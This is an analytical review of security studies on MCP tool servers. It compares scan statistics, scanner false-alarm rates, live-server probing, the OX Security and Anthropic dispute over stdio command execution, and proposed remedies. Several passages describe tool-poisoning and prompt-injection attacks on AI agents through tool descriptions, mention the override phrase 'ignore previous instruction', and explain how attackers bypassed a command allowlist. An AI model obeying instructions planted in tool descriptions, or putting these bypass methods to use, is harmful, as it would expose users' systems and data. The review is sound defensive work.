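| Hasan and colleagues | 583 repositories | Official list and GitHub search, at least ten stars | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities | How the findings were grouped, not whether they were real |
| Hasan and colleagues, second scan | 73 repositories | Random sample of the 583 | 5.5% with potential tool poisoning | No check reported |
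| Li and Gao | About 31,000 registry entries | Four registries that link to code | 833 vulnerable, 18 with suspicious descriptions | 41 of the 833, and the 18 descriptions |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories | More than 100 stars | 86.0% with at least one weakness | The pipeline has no manual stage |
| TrendAI | 9,695 repositories | Listed on GitHub, some also in three other directories | 2,259 with more than a missing login (23.3%) | A random sample of findings |
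| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 different servers, over 37,288 of them runnable | Public repositories | Scanners call 96.89% risky | A sample of alerts |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Answered on the public internet | 68 vulnerabilities | All 68 |

### Two scans of popular projects

Hasan and colleagues collected the 1,899 repositories cited in their abstract, but then dropped those with fewer than ten stars. The 7.2% figure is 42 of the remaining 583. Half of those 42 had exposed credentials, such as an OpenAI key or a GitHub token left in the code.

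The eight types of vulnerability they report do not include command injection, path traversal or SSRF, which dominate the public reports. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often P6, unvalidated high-risk inputs, occurs. The scan also found nothing in the 61 official servers, though Akamai later found serious flaws in official servers.

The 5.5% figure for tool poisoning is based on four servers. Hasan and colleagues ran mcp-scan, a specialised program, on a random sample of 83 repositories. It worked on 73 and flagged four. With a sample this small, the true share of servers it would flag could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues write in the abstract that the four servers exhibit tool poisoning, but in the results section they call it potential tool poisoning.

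Kumar and colleagues' figure of 86.0%, by contrast, may be too high. Their scanners produced 15,962 findings, or about 84 for each affected repository. Missing authorization and missing authentication account for 46% of the findings, but stdio servers are supposed to skip the protocol's login, so many of these findings may describe local servers that follow the protocol.

One of the scanners used 54 search rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted. The researchers revised each rule until it ran without errors, which tests its syntax but not its accuracy. The study rates most repositories "High" or "Very High" risk. It sets the lowest-scoring repository to 0 and the highest to 100, so these ratings show risk relative to the other repositories, not absolute danger.

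### What the registries contain

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers but analysed the code of only about 31,000. Of those, 833 (2.7%) were vulnerable, with the share ranging from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.44% on mcp.so. Some entries lead to the same repository, so these are shares of listings rather than of distinct repositories.

Li and Gao checked 41 of the vulnerable servers by hand and confirmed 37. They required a tool's argument to reach a dangerous operation without validation, which is almost exactly P6. If the same accuracy holds in all four registries, about 2.4% of the listings lead to a server with a real flaw of this kind. The true share is probably higher, because Li and Gao used a scanner's default rules and could not extract every tool. Sun and colleagues used a stricter standard, a working attack, and found a much lower figure, at most 0.3% of the projects they scanned.

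The 18 suspicious descriptions make deliberate tool poisoning look very rare. Most belonged to demonstrations, including a server built to teach people about vulnerabilities. However, Li and Gao searched for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels, so they would have missed a malicious instruction written as a plausible business rule.

Five of the 18 came from servers that appeared benign but contained instructions for the model to call another tool. One email server's description included an instruction to use a second tool to remove messages from the inbox. This resembles P1 (policy in descriptions) and shows that a scanner can mistake a developer's shortcut for an attack.

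### What happens when people check the alerts

Chen and colleagues found that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real, and different scanners gave inconsistent results for the same servers.

The 96.89% figure is a share of servers, while the scanners' accuracy is measured per alert, so halving 96.89% would not give the true rate of unsafe servers. If a server is typical of the sample and has a single alert, the chance that it has a real problem is less than 50%. But if it has four alerts, each right 40% of the time and independent of the others, the chance that at least one is real is 87%. In practice, the chance would be lower, because a badly written rule tends to misfire repeatedly on the same code. The study shows that the scanners are unreliable, but it does not establish what share of servers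 are unsafe.

AI reviewers can raise even more false alarms. In *Hunt Them All* (May 2026), Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent examine about 19,000 repositories. According to ThreatCluster's repost of the study, the agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random 2,287 of these to a third agent, then reviewed the 438 it upheld. They report that 4.1% of AI-identified vulnerabilities were exploitable.

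*MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) covered a smaller set of 33 local servers. Pattern matching raised 27 alerts, six of which were genuine concerns. All eight prompt-injection alerts came from ordinary instructions to call one function before another.

| Study | What a person checked | How much was real |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 41 servers with a suspected flaw | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | A sample of alerts from existing scanners | Under 50% |
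| Cankurt | 27 pattern matches | 22% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Vulnerabilities identified by AI | 4.1% |

These studies used different standards. A missing check can be a real mistake even if nobody can exploit it yet, so the last row doesn't mean that the other 95.9% were false alarms. The error rates vary too widely to correct an unchecked figure by assuming a typical rate. Kumar and colleagues' 86.0% is best read as the share of popular Python servers that a scanner flags.

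Scanners also miss attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan, the scanner that Hasan and colleagues used, detected four of them, partly because it looks mainly at tool descriptions and many of the attacks were elsewhere. A user who sees a clean result may not know about this limitation.

### Does popularity predict safety?

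TrendAI used the same AI-driven sweep to ask whether a cautious user can rely on stars and badges. Of the 9,695 servers, 5,832 had at least one security issue. TrendAI excluded 3,573 whose only issue was a missing login, which left 2,259 servers with 4,982 issues. Those issues still include 2,054 missing logins, the largest category, followed by arbitrary file access (880), denial of service (490), command injection (476) and SSRF (422).

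The average number of issues per server hardly changed with a project's GitHub stars, its number of code changes (from a few to hundreds), or whether a directory had marked it as verified. TrendAI concludes that none of these signals reliably indicates security.

That is good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. TrendAI calls the 2,259 servers confirmed, although people had reviewed only a sample of the findings. False alarms can hide a real difference. Suppose obscure servers had an average of 0.10 real flaws each and popular ones 0.05, and both had 1.2 false alarms. The totals would average 1.30 and 1.25, which would look the same on a chart even though popular servers had half as many real flaws.

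TrendAI also appears to compare only servers that had issues. If so, its averages measure how many issues an affected server has, but not how likely a server is to be affected. Popular projects also tend to contain more code, so an equal count could mean fewer mistakes per line. These results therefore don't prove that a badge is uninformative, although it can't replace reading the code.

### Probing live servers

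Padilla's study tested running servers, so it doesn't count flaws in code that nobody runs. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, a program gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, up to 4,110 in a run, and sent each an MCP handshake. It found 640 different live servers. A second program tested 414 of them for nine classes of vulnerability. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers.

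One was an SQL injection in lectorium-corpus-mcp, a server that searches a collection of documents. A search term that made the query's condition always true returned a far larger response than usual. Another was SSRF in epwforge, a document-processing server. When Padilla asked it to fetch the cloud metadata endpoint, it took 11.9 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla infers that the cloud credentials were accessible, but a request that timed out would also be slow.

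The 68 confirmed vulnerabilities are the study's most reliable result. One server could have several of them, so at most 16% of the servers tested are affected. The automatic counts are higher in total, with 38 servers flagged for command injection and 47 for tool poisoning. However, Padilla has not measured the tests' accuracy and advises treating these counts as estimates.

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, including some protected by an API key or a fixed token. In the one run where Padilla counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, the total was 106 of 464 (about 23%). Describing 91.8% as the rate of unauthenticated servers, as the paper's discussion does, conflates the two measures.

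Even as a figure for OAuth, 91.8% is too high, because Padilla's program counted a server as live only if it answered the handshake successfully without credentials. A server that follows the protocol's login procedure refuses the first request with a 401, so the program would have left out most servers with a working OAuth login. The larger scan by Zhou and colleagues, which found 40.55% of live servers open, is a better guide to the internet as a whole.

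**Shell access.** Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run shell commands with no access control. Padilla identified them largely by names and descriptions, such as `run_command`, so some may accept only a few fixed commands or run in a disposable sandbox. The total covers all 640 servers, and one server can offer many tools, so the number of servers is more informative. In the largest run, 41 of 464 servers (8.8%) received the critical rating, which Padilla equates with shell access without a login. If even half of those ratings are right, a stranger can run commands on about 20 servers.

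**Disappearing servers.** Three days after the third run, 193 of the 464 servers it had found no longer answered. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy without security review, but a short-lived server may be a test. The scan itself may also explain part of the change. Between the second and third runs, the number of live servers found rose from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. The scan's percentages describe a few days in July and may not hold a week later.

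### Why reported flaws look so severe

Public vulnerability records are checked more thoroughly than scanner alerts, but they are a poor sample of everyday mistakes. In He and colleagues' dataset of 24 MCP vulnerabilities, 14 are rated Critical and seven High, together 87.5%. The share of all mistakes that are severe may be quite different, because somebody has to find a flaw, decide to report it and get it a record, and a flaw that gives an attacker control of a machine is more likely to pass all three steps than one that slows a server down. He and colleagues also warn that the dataset is small and depends on what people disclose.

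The mix of flaws differs accordingly. TrendAI's sweep found nearly twice as many cases of arbitrary file access as of command injection. Command injection leads path traversal by seven to five in the 24 records and by three to one in the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. The sweep also found hundreds of cases each of denial of service and SSRF, whereas the 24 records include one case of denial of service and none of SSRF. TrendAI's individual alerts are unreliable, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction.

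The dataset is also missing severe cases. He and colleagues say their filtering kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories, but their list omits CVE-2025-49596, a critical flaw in the official MCP Inspector that their paper mentions, and CVE-2025-5276, the original Markdownify flaw. The cause may be a search result that was sorted as text and cut off partway. Sorted that way, the 2025 records on the list run from 66414 to 9654, and both missing numbers come before that range. TrendAI counts 95 CVEs for MCP servers in 2025 alone, while only 11 of He and colleagues' 24 records concern servers.

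The dataset also cannot show whether the mistakes are becoming more or less common. The sources give only a year for 20 of the 24 records, and the researchers' program entered those dates as 1 January. As a result, 14 flaws appear to date from January 2025, including ones in mcp-server-git that Anthropic fixed in December 2025.

### Which mistakes are common

Running a network server without requiring a login is the best-documented mistake. One scan found it on roughly a quarter of the live servers it reached, and another, independent scan found it on roughly two fifths. Nobody has measured how many of those servers have anything to protect.

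The evidence for P6 is nearly as strong, though its frequency is less certain. Researchers have confirmed unvalidated arguments, by hand or with a working attack, in registry listings, open-source projects and live servers. A narrow test found them in two or three percent of listings. TrendAI's broader and mostly unchecked sweep found issues beyond a missing login on 23% of servers, but that figure includes other kinds of flaws.

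Credentials left in code are less common. Hasan and colleagues found them in 3.6% of the projects they scanned. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so, and five were still valid. Deliberately poisoned descriptions appear to be rare in public registries, but the searches for them were crude.

For the other pitfalls there are examples but no rates:

- **P1 (policy in descriptions).** Li and Gao's five servers and Cankurt's eight false alarms show that developers put instructions to the model in descriptions. Both turned up in searches for attacks, so neither number indicates how common the habit is.
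- **P2 (permissive schemas).** A study would have to judge which parameters are dangerous and which values each server ought to accept. None of these studies did.
- **P3 (cross-tool forwarding).** Zhao and colleagues counted tools that could form a leak, not cases of the mistake itself, which only a trace can confirm.
- **P4 (image-to-tool leakage).** Apart from Hao and Tan's tests on their own servers, there is little to go on, because no large study has looked for servers that return images unchecked.
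- **P5 (missing audit logs).** Neither TrendAI's ten categories nor Padilla's results include missing logs. An outside tester can't see whether a server keeps a log, and a missing one seldom earns a CVE.

The lack of figures for P3, P4 and P5 is therefore no reason to think they are rare. P5 would be the easiest to measure, because a reviewer with the source code could check whether each high-risk tool writes a log entry.

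### Local and private servers

Padilla excluded stdio servers but acknowledged that they may be the majority. The scans of public repositories cover much of the code that people run locally, but they don't show how people run it or which folders and accounts they let it use. Cankurt specifically audited local servers, but 33 servers are too few to estimate a rate.

Researchers know the least about servers like the office server, which a company writes for its own staff, because their code isn't in public repositories and their addresses don't appear in search engines. The closest evidence is from TrendAI, which reports 77 issues in seven of an unnamed commercial vendor's servers, including SQL injection and directory queries that need no login. The vendor's servers connect agents to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems. But a vendor's product differs from a tool that one employee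 wrote in an afternoon, so these findings may not apply to in-house servers.

Private servers could be either more secure or less secure than public ones. A firewall may keep strangers away from an open port, and a security team may review the code. But private servers also hold more valuable data than most demonstration servers, and no outside researcher will report a flaw in them. A company that wants to know how common these mistakes are on its own systems has to list all its servers, including those that employees set up themselves, and test whether each one accepts calls without a credential or with arguments it should refuse.

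## Why the same mistakes keep being made

These mistakes appear in servers from Anthropic, Square and Alibaba as well as in weekend projects, so carelessness doesn't explain them. He et al. list two flaws in Anthropic's Git server, both rated critical. Researchers and security companies have proposed more specific causes, including insecure defaults, copied code, misplaced attention and too few reviewers.

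The evidence for all of these causes is indirect. The studies described so far examined code, live servers, attacks and users, but none observed developers writing a server or compared developers who worked under different conditions. They can make a cause plausible, and sometimes show that it can't be the whole explanation, but they can't show how many mistakes it accounts for.

### Insecure defaults

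Padilla argues that missing logins are a structural problem. The protocol started with local servers, which need no login. When developers began to put servers on the network, the development kits didn't require them to add a login. Padilla writes that the usual command for creating a new server produces an HTTP server without a login, although the paper doesn't demonstrate this.

Padilla compares this with Redis and Elasticsearch, two data stores that used to accept network connections without authentication by default. In both cases, the quickest way to get a working system also left it open. MCP is harder to fix, though, because developers build servers with many different SDKs. The Python, Go and Rust SDKs each needed their own fix for DNS rebinding.

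Defaults explain why servers lack a login better than they explain why logins are faulty. About 59% of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan used OAuth or a key, so developers often do add authentication. Yet all 119 OAuth servers the team could test had at least one flaw. Defaults also can't explain a database query built by pasting in a search term, since the developer writes that query.

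Two recent changes make it possible to test Padilla's explanation. Newer versions of the Python kit turn on rebinding protection for local servers by default, and newer versions of Langflow leave automatic login off. If defaults matter as much as Padilla thinks, far fewer installations of the newer versions should be exposed. A small difference would suggest that people undo the safer defaults to get their systems working.

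### The dispute over stdio

In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much a developer kit should protect people from dangers they don't know about.

A client has to start a local server before using it, so the client's configuration contains a command, such as `python`, and arguments, such as the server's filename. The official kits run the command and then try to communicate with the new process. If the process isn't an MCP server, the client gets an error, but the command has already run.

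On a user's own laptop this is usually acceptable, because the user could have typed the command anyway. It becomes dangerous when a web application lets visitors add servers and passes their settings to the kit, because a visitor can then run any program on the application's host machine. The vulnerable program is the one that connects to tool servers, although it may also be a server itself, as Langflow is.

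OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a systemic vulnerability in the official kits. OX Security made more than 30 disclosures, obtained at least ten CVEs and ran commands on six live platforms.

OX Security's best argument is that many separate teams made the same mistake. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists five earlier reports in which other researchers had found the problem in individual products. Some of the affected developers had even tried to prevent it. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the agent platform Letta offered only remote servers in its web interface, but its back end still accepted stdio settings from anyone who sent them directly. Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX Security got past this because one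 of the permitted programs can run another command given in its arguments. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying, "Developers are not security engineers." They conclude that tens of thousands of implementers can't each be expected to discover and fix the problem.

Anthropic's best argument is that a function for starting programs has to start programs, as Python's `subprocess.run` does. Only the application's developer knows whether a command comes from a fixed file or from a stranger. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a client already has full control over the server process it starts, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic told OX Security that the design was a secure default. The security company Cantina adds that the project's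 guidance already treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for consent and sandboxing.

The Flowise case also weakens the argument for one of OX Security's proposed remedies, an allowlist of commands in the official kits. A useful list would have to include programs such as `python` and `npx`, whose purpose is to run other people's code.

However, Anthropic's replies don't cover everything OX Security found. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic says the attack requires the user's permission to change a file. This is true of most of the coding assistants, which ask before they edit their list of servers, but not of a web application where the attacker fills in a form and nobody else approves anything. The security policy has a similar gap, because it discusses attacks between a client and a server, whereas in the web applications a third person chooses the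 command.

An installation is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command, so OX Security's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. The list of failures also doesn't include a count of projects that use the same function safely, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a developer is to make the mistake.

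On balance, the check belongs in the application, as Anthropic says, but so many similar failures are a good reason to make the danger harder to overlook. OX Security also suggested a setting with "unsafe" in its name, which developers would have to switch on before the kit ran arbitrary commands. The setting wouldn't protect an application that had switched it on, but it would warn the developer and give reviewers something to search for. It would lose much of its value if tutorials switched it on routinely. ITPro reports that Anthropic instead updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters.

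Without waiting for the kits to change, developers of such applications can let visitors choose from complete commands with fixed arguments and make the back end refuse any other stdio settings.

### Copied code and AI-written code

A mistake can spread through dependencies. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, used an adapter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The adapter passed a visitor's command to Anthropic's kit unchanged. According to OX Security, FastMCP, another widely used kit, does the same. Official kits can also share a flaw because they implement the same feature in the same way, so the Model Context Protocol project's security policy is to check its other kits when someone reports a flaw in one.

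Mistakes also recur because developers copy code. Markdownify's faulty address check apparently came from another project. OX Security lists a flaw in the package `create-mcp-server-stdio`, whose name suggests that it generates new servers from a template. A flaw in a template is particularly hard to remove, because updating the template doesn't fix servers already generated from it.

These cases show that developers copy flawed code, but not how much of the problem copying causes. A researcher could measure this by checking how many flawed servers share the same faulty lines. If few do, developers are mostly making the mistake independently. That is quite possible, because pasting a value into a command is often the shortest way to write the function.

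OX Security also blames AI-assisted coding, which lets people with limited expertise publish more software. This is plausible, because a coding model may reproduce an unsafe pattern that is common in public code, and a user who can't read the result won't notice a missing check. But OX Security gives no flaw rate for AI-written servers, and it sells a product that looks for this stdio pattern in AI-generated code. A coding assistant might also add checks that a beginner would have left out.

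A fair test would compare servers that do the same job, written with and without AI by developers of similar experience. Otherwise, a high flaw rate among AI-written servers might only mean that beginners use AI more.

### Watching the model and forgetting the API

Developers new to agents may also repeat these mistakes because they worry about what the model might do and forget about the ordinary API underneath, which has the usual web vulnerabilities, as *MCPGuard* (Wang et al.) notes.

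Existing defences give this idea some support. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system best placed to stop them, then assesses which attacks 13 defence products and prototypes were designed to handle. Eleven of the 13 address poisoned tool descriptions, but only two address weak authentication on the server. However, this shows what vendors and researchers have built, which may differ from what server developers think about. The comparison also leaves out general web security tools, which already deal with many API flaws.

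Interviews by Song and colleagues are a reason to doubt that people who work with MCP generally neglect traditional security. Even participants with security and development experience knew little about attacks through tool descriptions, and they concentrated on familiar matters such as databases, file operations and connections to outside services. However, they were judging other people's servers and might behave differently when writing their own.

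Developers also make some mistakes even when they are careful, as the one unchecked parameter in the Apache Doris server shows. The attention argument would have stronger support if researchers found that developers validate inputs properly in their ordinary web APIs but not when a model supplies the values.

### Lone maintainers and short-lived servers

Padilla found that most developers of the vulnerable servers were individuals, many of whom had no security contact or procedure for handling reports. Some fixed a flaw within 24 hours, some didn't reply for weeks, and some had abandoned the code while it was still running in public. When a developer works alone, nobody else reads the code before release, and a known flaw can stay open for a long time.

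Working alone explains slow repairs better than it explains the original mistakes. Anthropic and Alibaba have plenty of staff, but their servers had similar flaws. To show that working alone makes mistakes more likely, a study would have to compare flaw rates in individual and team projects of similar size.

Padilla also blames haste, because so many servers disappear within days. But in the same data, the most dangerous servers seem to last longer than the rest. Of the 41 servers rated critical in the third scan, nine (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). If the rating made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in a hundred, assuming the servers came and went independently. Padilla suggests that the critical servers probably support real work, in which case hasty experiments don't explain the worst cases.

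### Registries that accept almost anything

A registry could catch a mistake before users install the server, and rejecting the server would give the developer a reason to fix the mistake. Song and colleagues tested three popular registries in 2025 with a weather server that called a hidden function. They stated in its documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three registries listed it, and one, Glama, labelled it safe to use.

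The hidden function did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had little to find, but anyone who read the documentation would have known what the server was for. The registries also link to code on GitHub instead of hosting it, so the code can change after a check. OX Security later got its own test entry into nine of 11 registries.

Song and colleagues then studied whether users could protect themselves. They built an imitation registry with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students in software or AI.

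| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose servers for a travel-planning agent, without a warning | 15 of 20 chose at least one malicious server |
| Find the four malicious servers, after a warning | One person found all four, and eight found none |
| Explain how each malicious server attacks | Nobody explained all four correctly |

About 75% of participants chose at least one malicious server, which is close to what chance would produce. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and picking three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time (1 − 84/286). Participants were choosing by function, as one of them said, and the malicious servers were designed to look useful.

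The study suggests that users put little pressure on developers to improve, though it can't show why developers write flawed servers because it only concerns the users who choose them. A user who can't recognise an openly malicious server even when warned is unlikely to notice that a legitimate one lacks an argument check. At least 14 of the 20 users said that star ratings, verified badges and similar assurances made them more trusting.

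### Why several ways in make it worse

The more controls a server needs, the more likely it is that one is missing. Suppose a developer gets each of six controls right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so nearly half of such servers would have at least one gap, which may be all an attacker needs if they can choose between entry points.

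Buying a security product doesn't remove the problem, because each product covers only some of the entry points. This table summarises the coverage that Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign to the 13 defences.

| Part of the system | Highest coverage by one defence | Defences that cover nothing there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 5 |
| Host application | 38% | 3 |
| Client or developer kit | 36% | 5 |
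| Server and its tools | 50% | 3 |
| Network connection | 50% | 10 |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 4 |

The percentages are shares of the listed attacks, based on what each defence is designed to do. Rostamzadeh and colleagues didn't test whether the defences work. They also describe registries inconsistently, first as one of the best-protected parts and then as one of the neglected ones. The network is probably better protected than the table suggests, because the comparison includes only defences made for MCP. Ordinary encryption already prevents most interception, and updated developer kits can block DNS rebinding.

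Gaps also persist because each party expects another to do the checking. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain told OX Security in the stdio dispute that the application's author must check untrusted input, and FastMCP referred to the specification. Cursor relied on the user to approve the change. But in the study by Song and colleagues, nine of the 20 participants admitted that they had stopped examining such requests closely after the first few. And 80% of participants thought registries should act as gatekeepers, although three registries had just accepted the researchers' test server.

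Even a conscientious party may not see enough to catch an attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a rug pull, in which a server turns malicious after the registry has checked it, when only the host can see what it does. The registry and the host therefore each have to check the server without relying on the other's result.

Some flaws look harmless until they are combined with something else. In a server that searches public vulnerability reports, *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces outside text to a dangerous operation several steps after the search. A reviewer who looked only at the search function would see a tool that reads public documents. The study ran its analyser on 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. In some of these paths, the harmful value came directly from a tool's arguments. Manual review covered only the highest-risk results,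 so the study may have missed other vulnerable paths.

Combining tools can also turn an earlier shortcut into a vulnerability. If the office server could only post weather reports, a free-text `channel` would be a minor fault. Once a colleague adds `read_mail`, the same argument can leak private messages. Reviewers of the new code might easily miss this, because the line that needs fixing hasn't changed.

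### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults in developer kits | Developers publish whatever the kit produces | Can't correct a flaw in the developer's own function |
| Registry checks | Nobody reviews the server before users find it | Private servers never go through a registry |
| Training | Developers don't know about the danger | Knowledgeable people still overlook things |
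| Gateways | Maintainers don't respond, and users stop reading warnings | Can't see inside the server, and attackers may find a way around |

**Secure defaults** are the best place to start because they also reach developers who never read a security guide. Padilla wants kits to require OAuth for HTTP servers unless the developer explicitly turns it off. But someone building a small tool may have no authorization server and would probably turn it off immediately. Existing OAuth servers also have flaws, so badly built logins could become the new common mistake. For small servers, a kit could generate a random access token at start-up and listen only on `127.0.0.1` until the developer changes the setting.

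Registry checks would work best if they produced few false alarms. Li and Gao's alerts mostly proved correct. They first scanned the code for dangerous operations, then checked whether each finding was inside a tool's own function. The list was short enough for the registries to contact the maintainers. Padilla also suggests that registries show whether a server requires a login, and that hosting platforms warn owners who publish shell tools without one. Hosting platforms could reach servers that no registry lists.

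Some indirect evidence supports **training**. In the user study by Song and colleagues, the six participants in security roles found 2.2 of the four malicious servers on average, while the other 14 found 0.7. But one of the six found none, and recognising a malicious server is a different skill from writing a safe one. A short exercise in which developers attack their own server would be more relevant than a general course.

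Gateways let a company apply one set of rules to many servers, including ones that are no longer maintained. Song and colleagues recommend building them into the client, where they could catch malicious instructions without relying on tired users. A gateway can block a forbidden destination, but it may miss a value that only does harm inside the server's code. It also offers no protection if callers can bypass it and connect directly to the server's port.

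Developers will copy an existing server anyway, so a company that writes its own servers should give them a safe template that combines several of these remedies. The template would include a working login, one wrapper that logs every call, and a test that fails until every tool that sends data rejects an unlisted destination.
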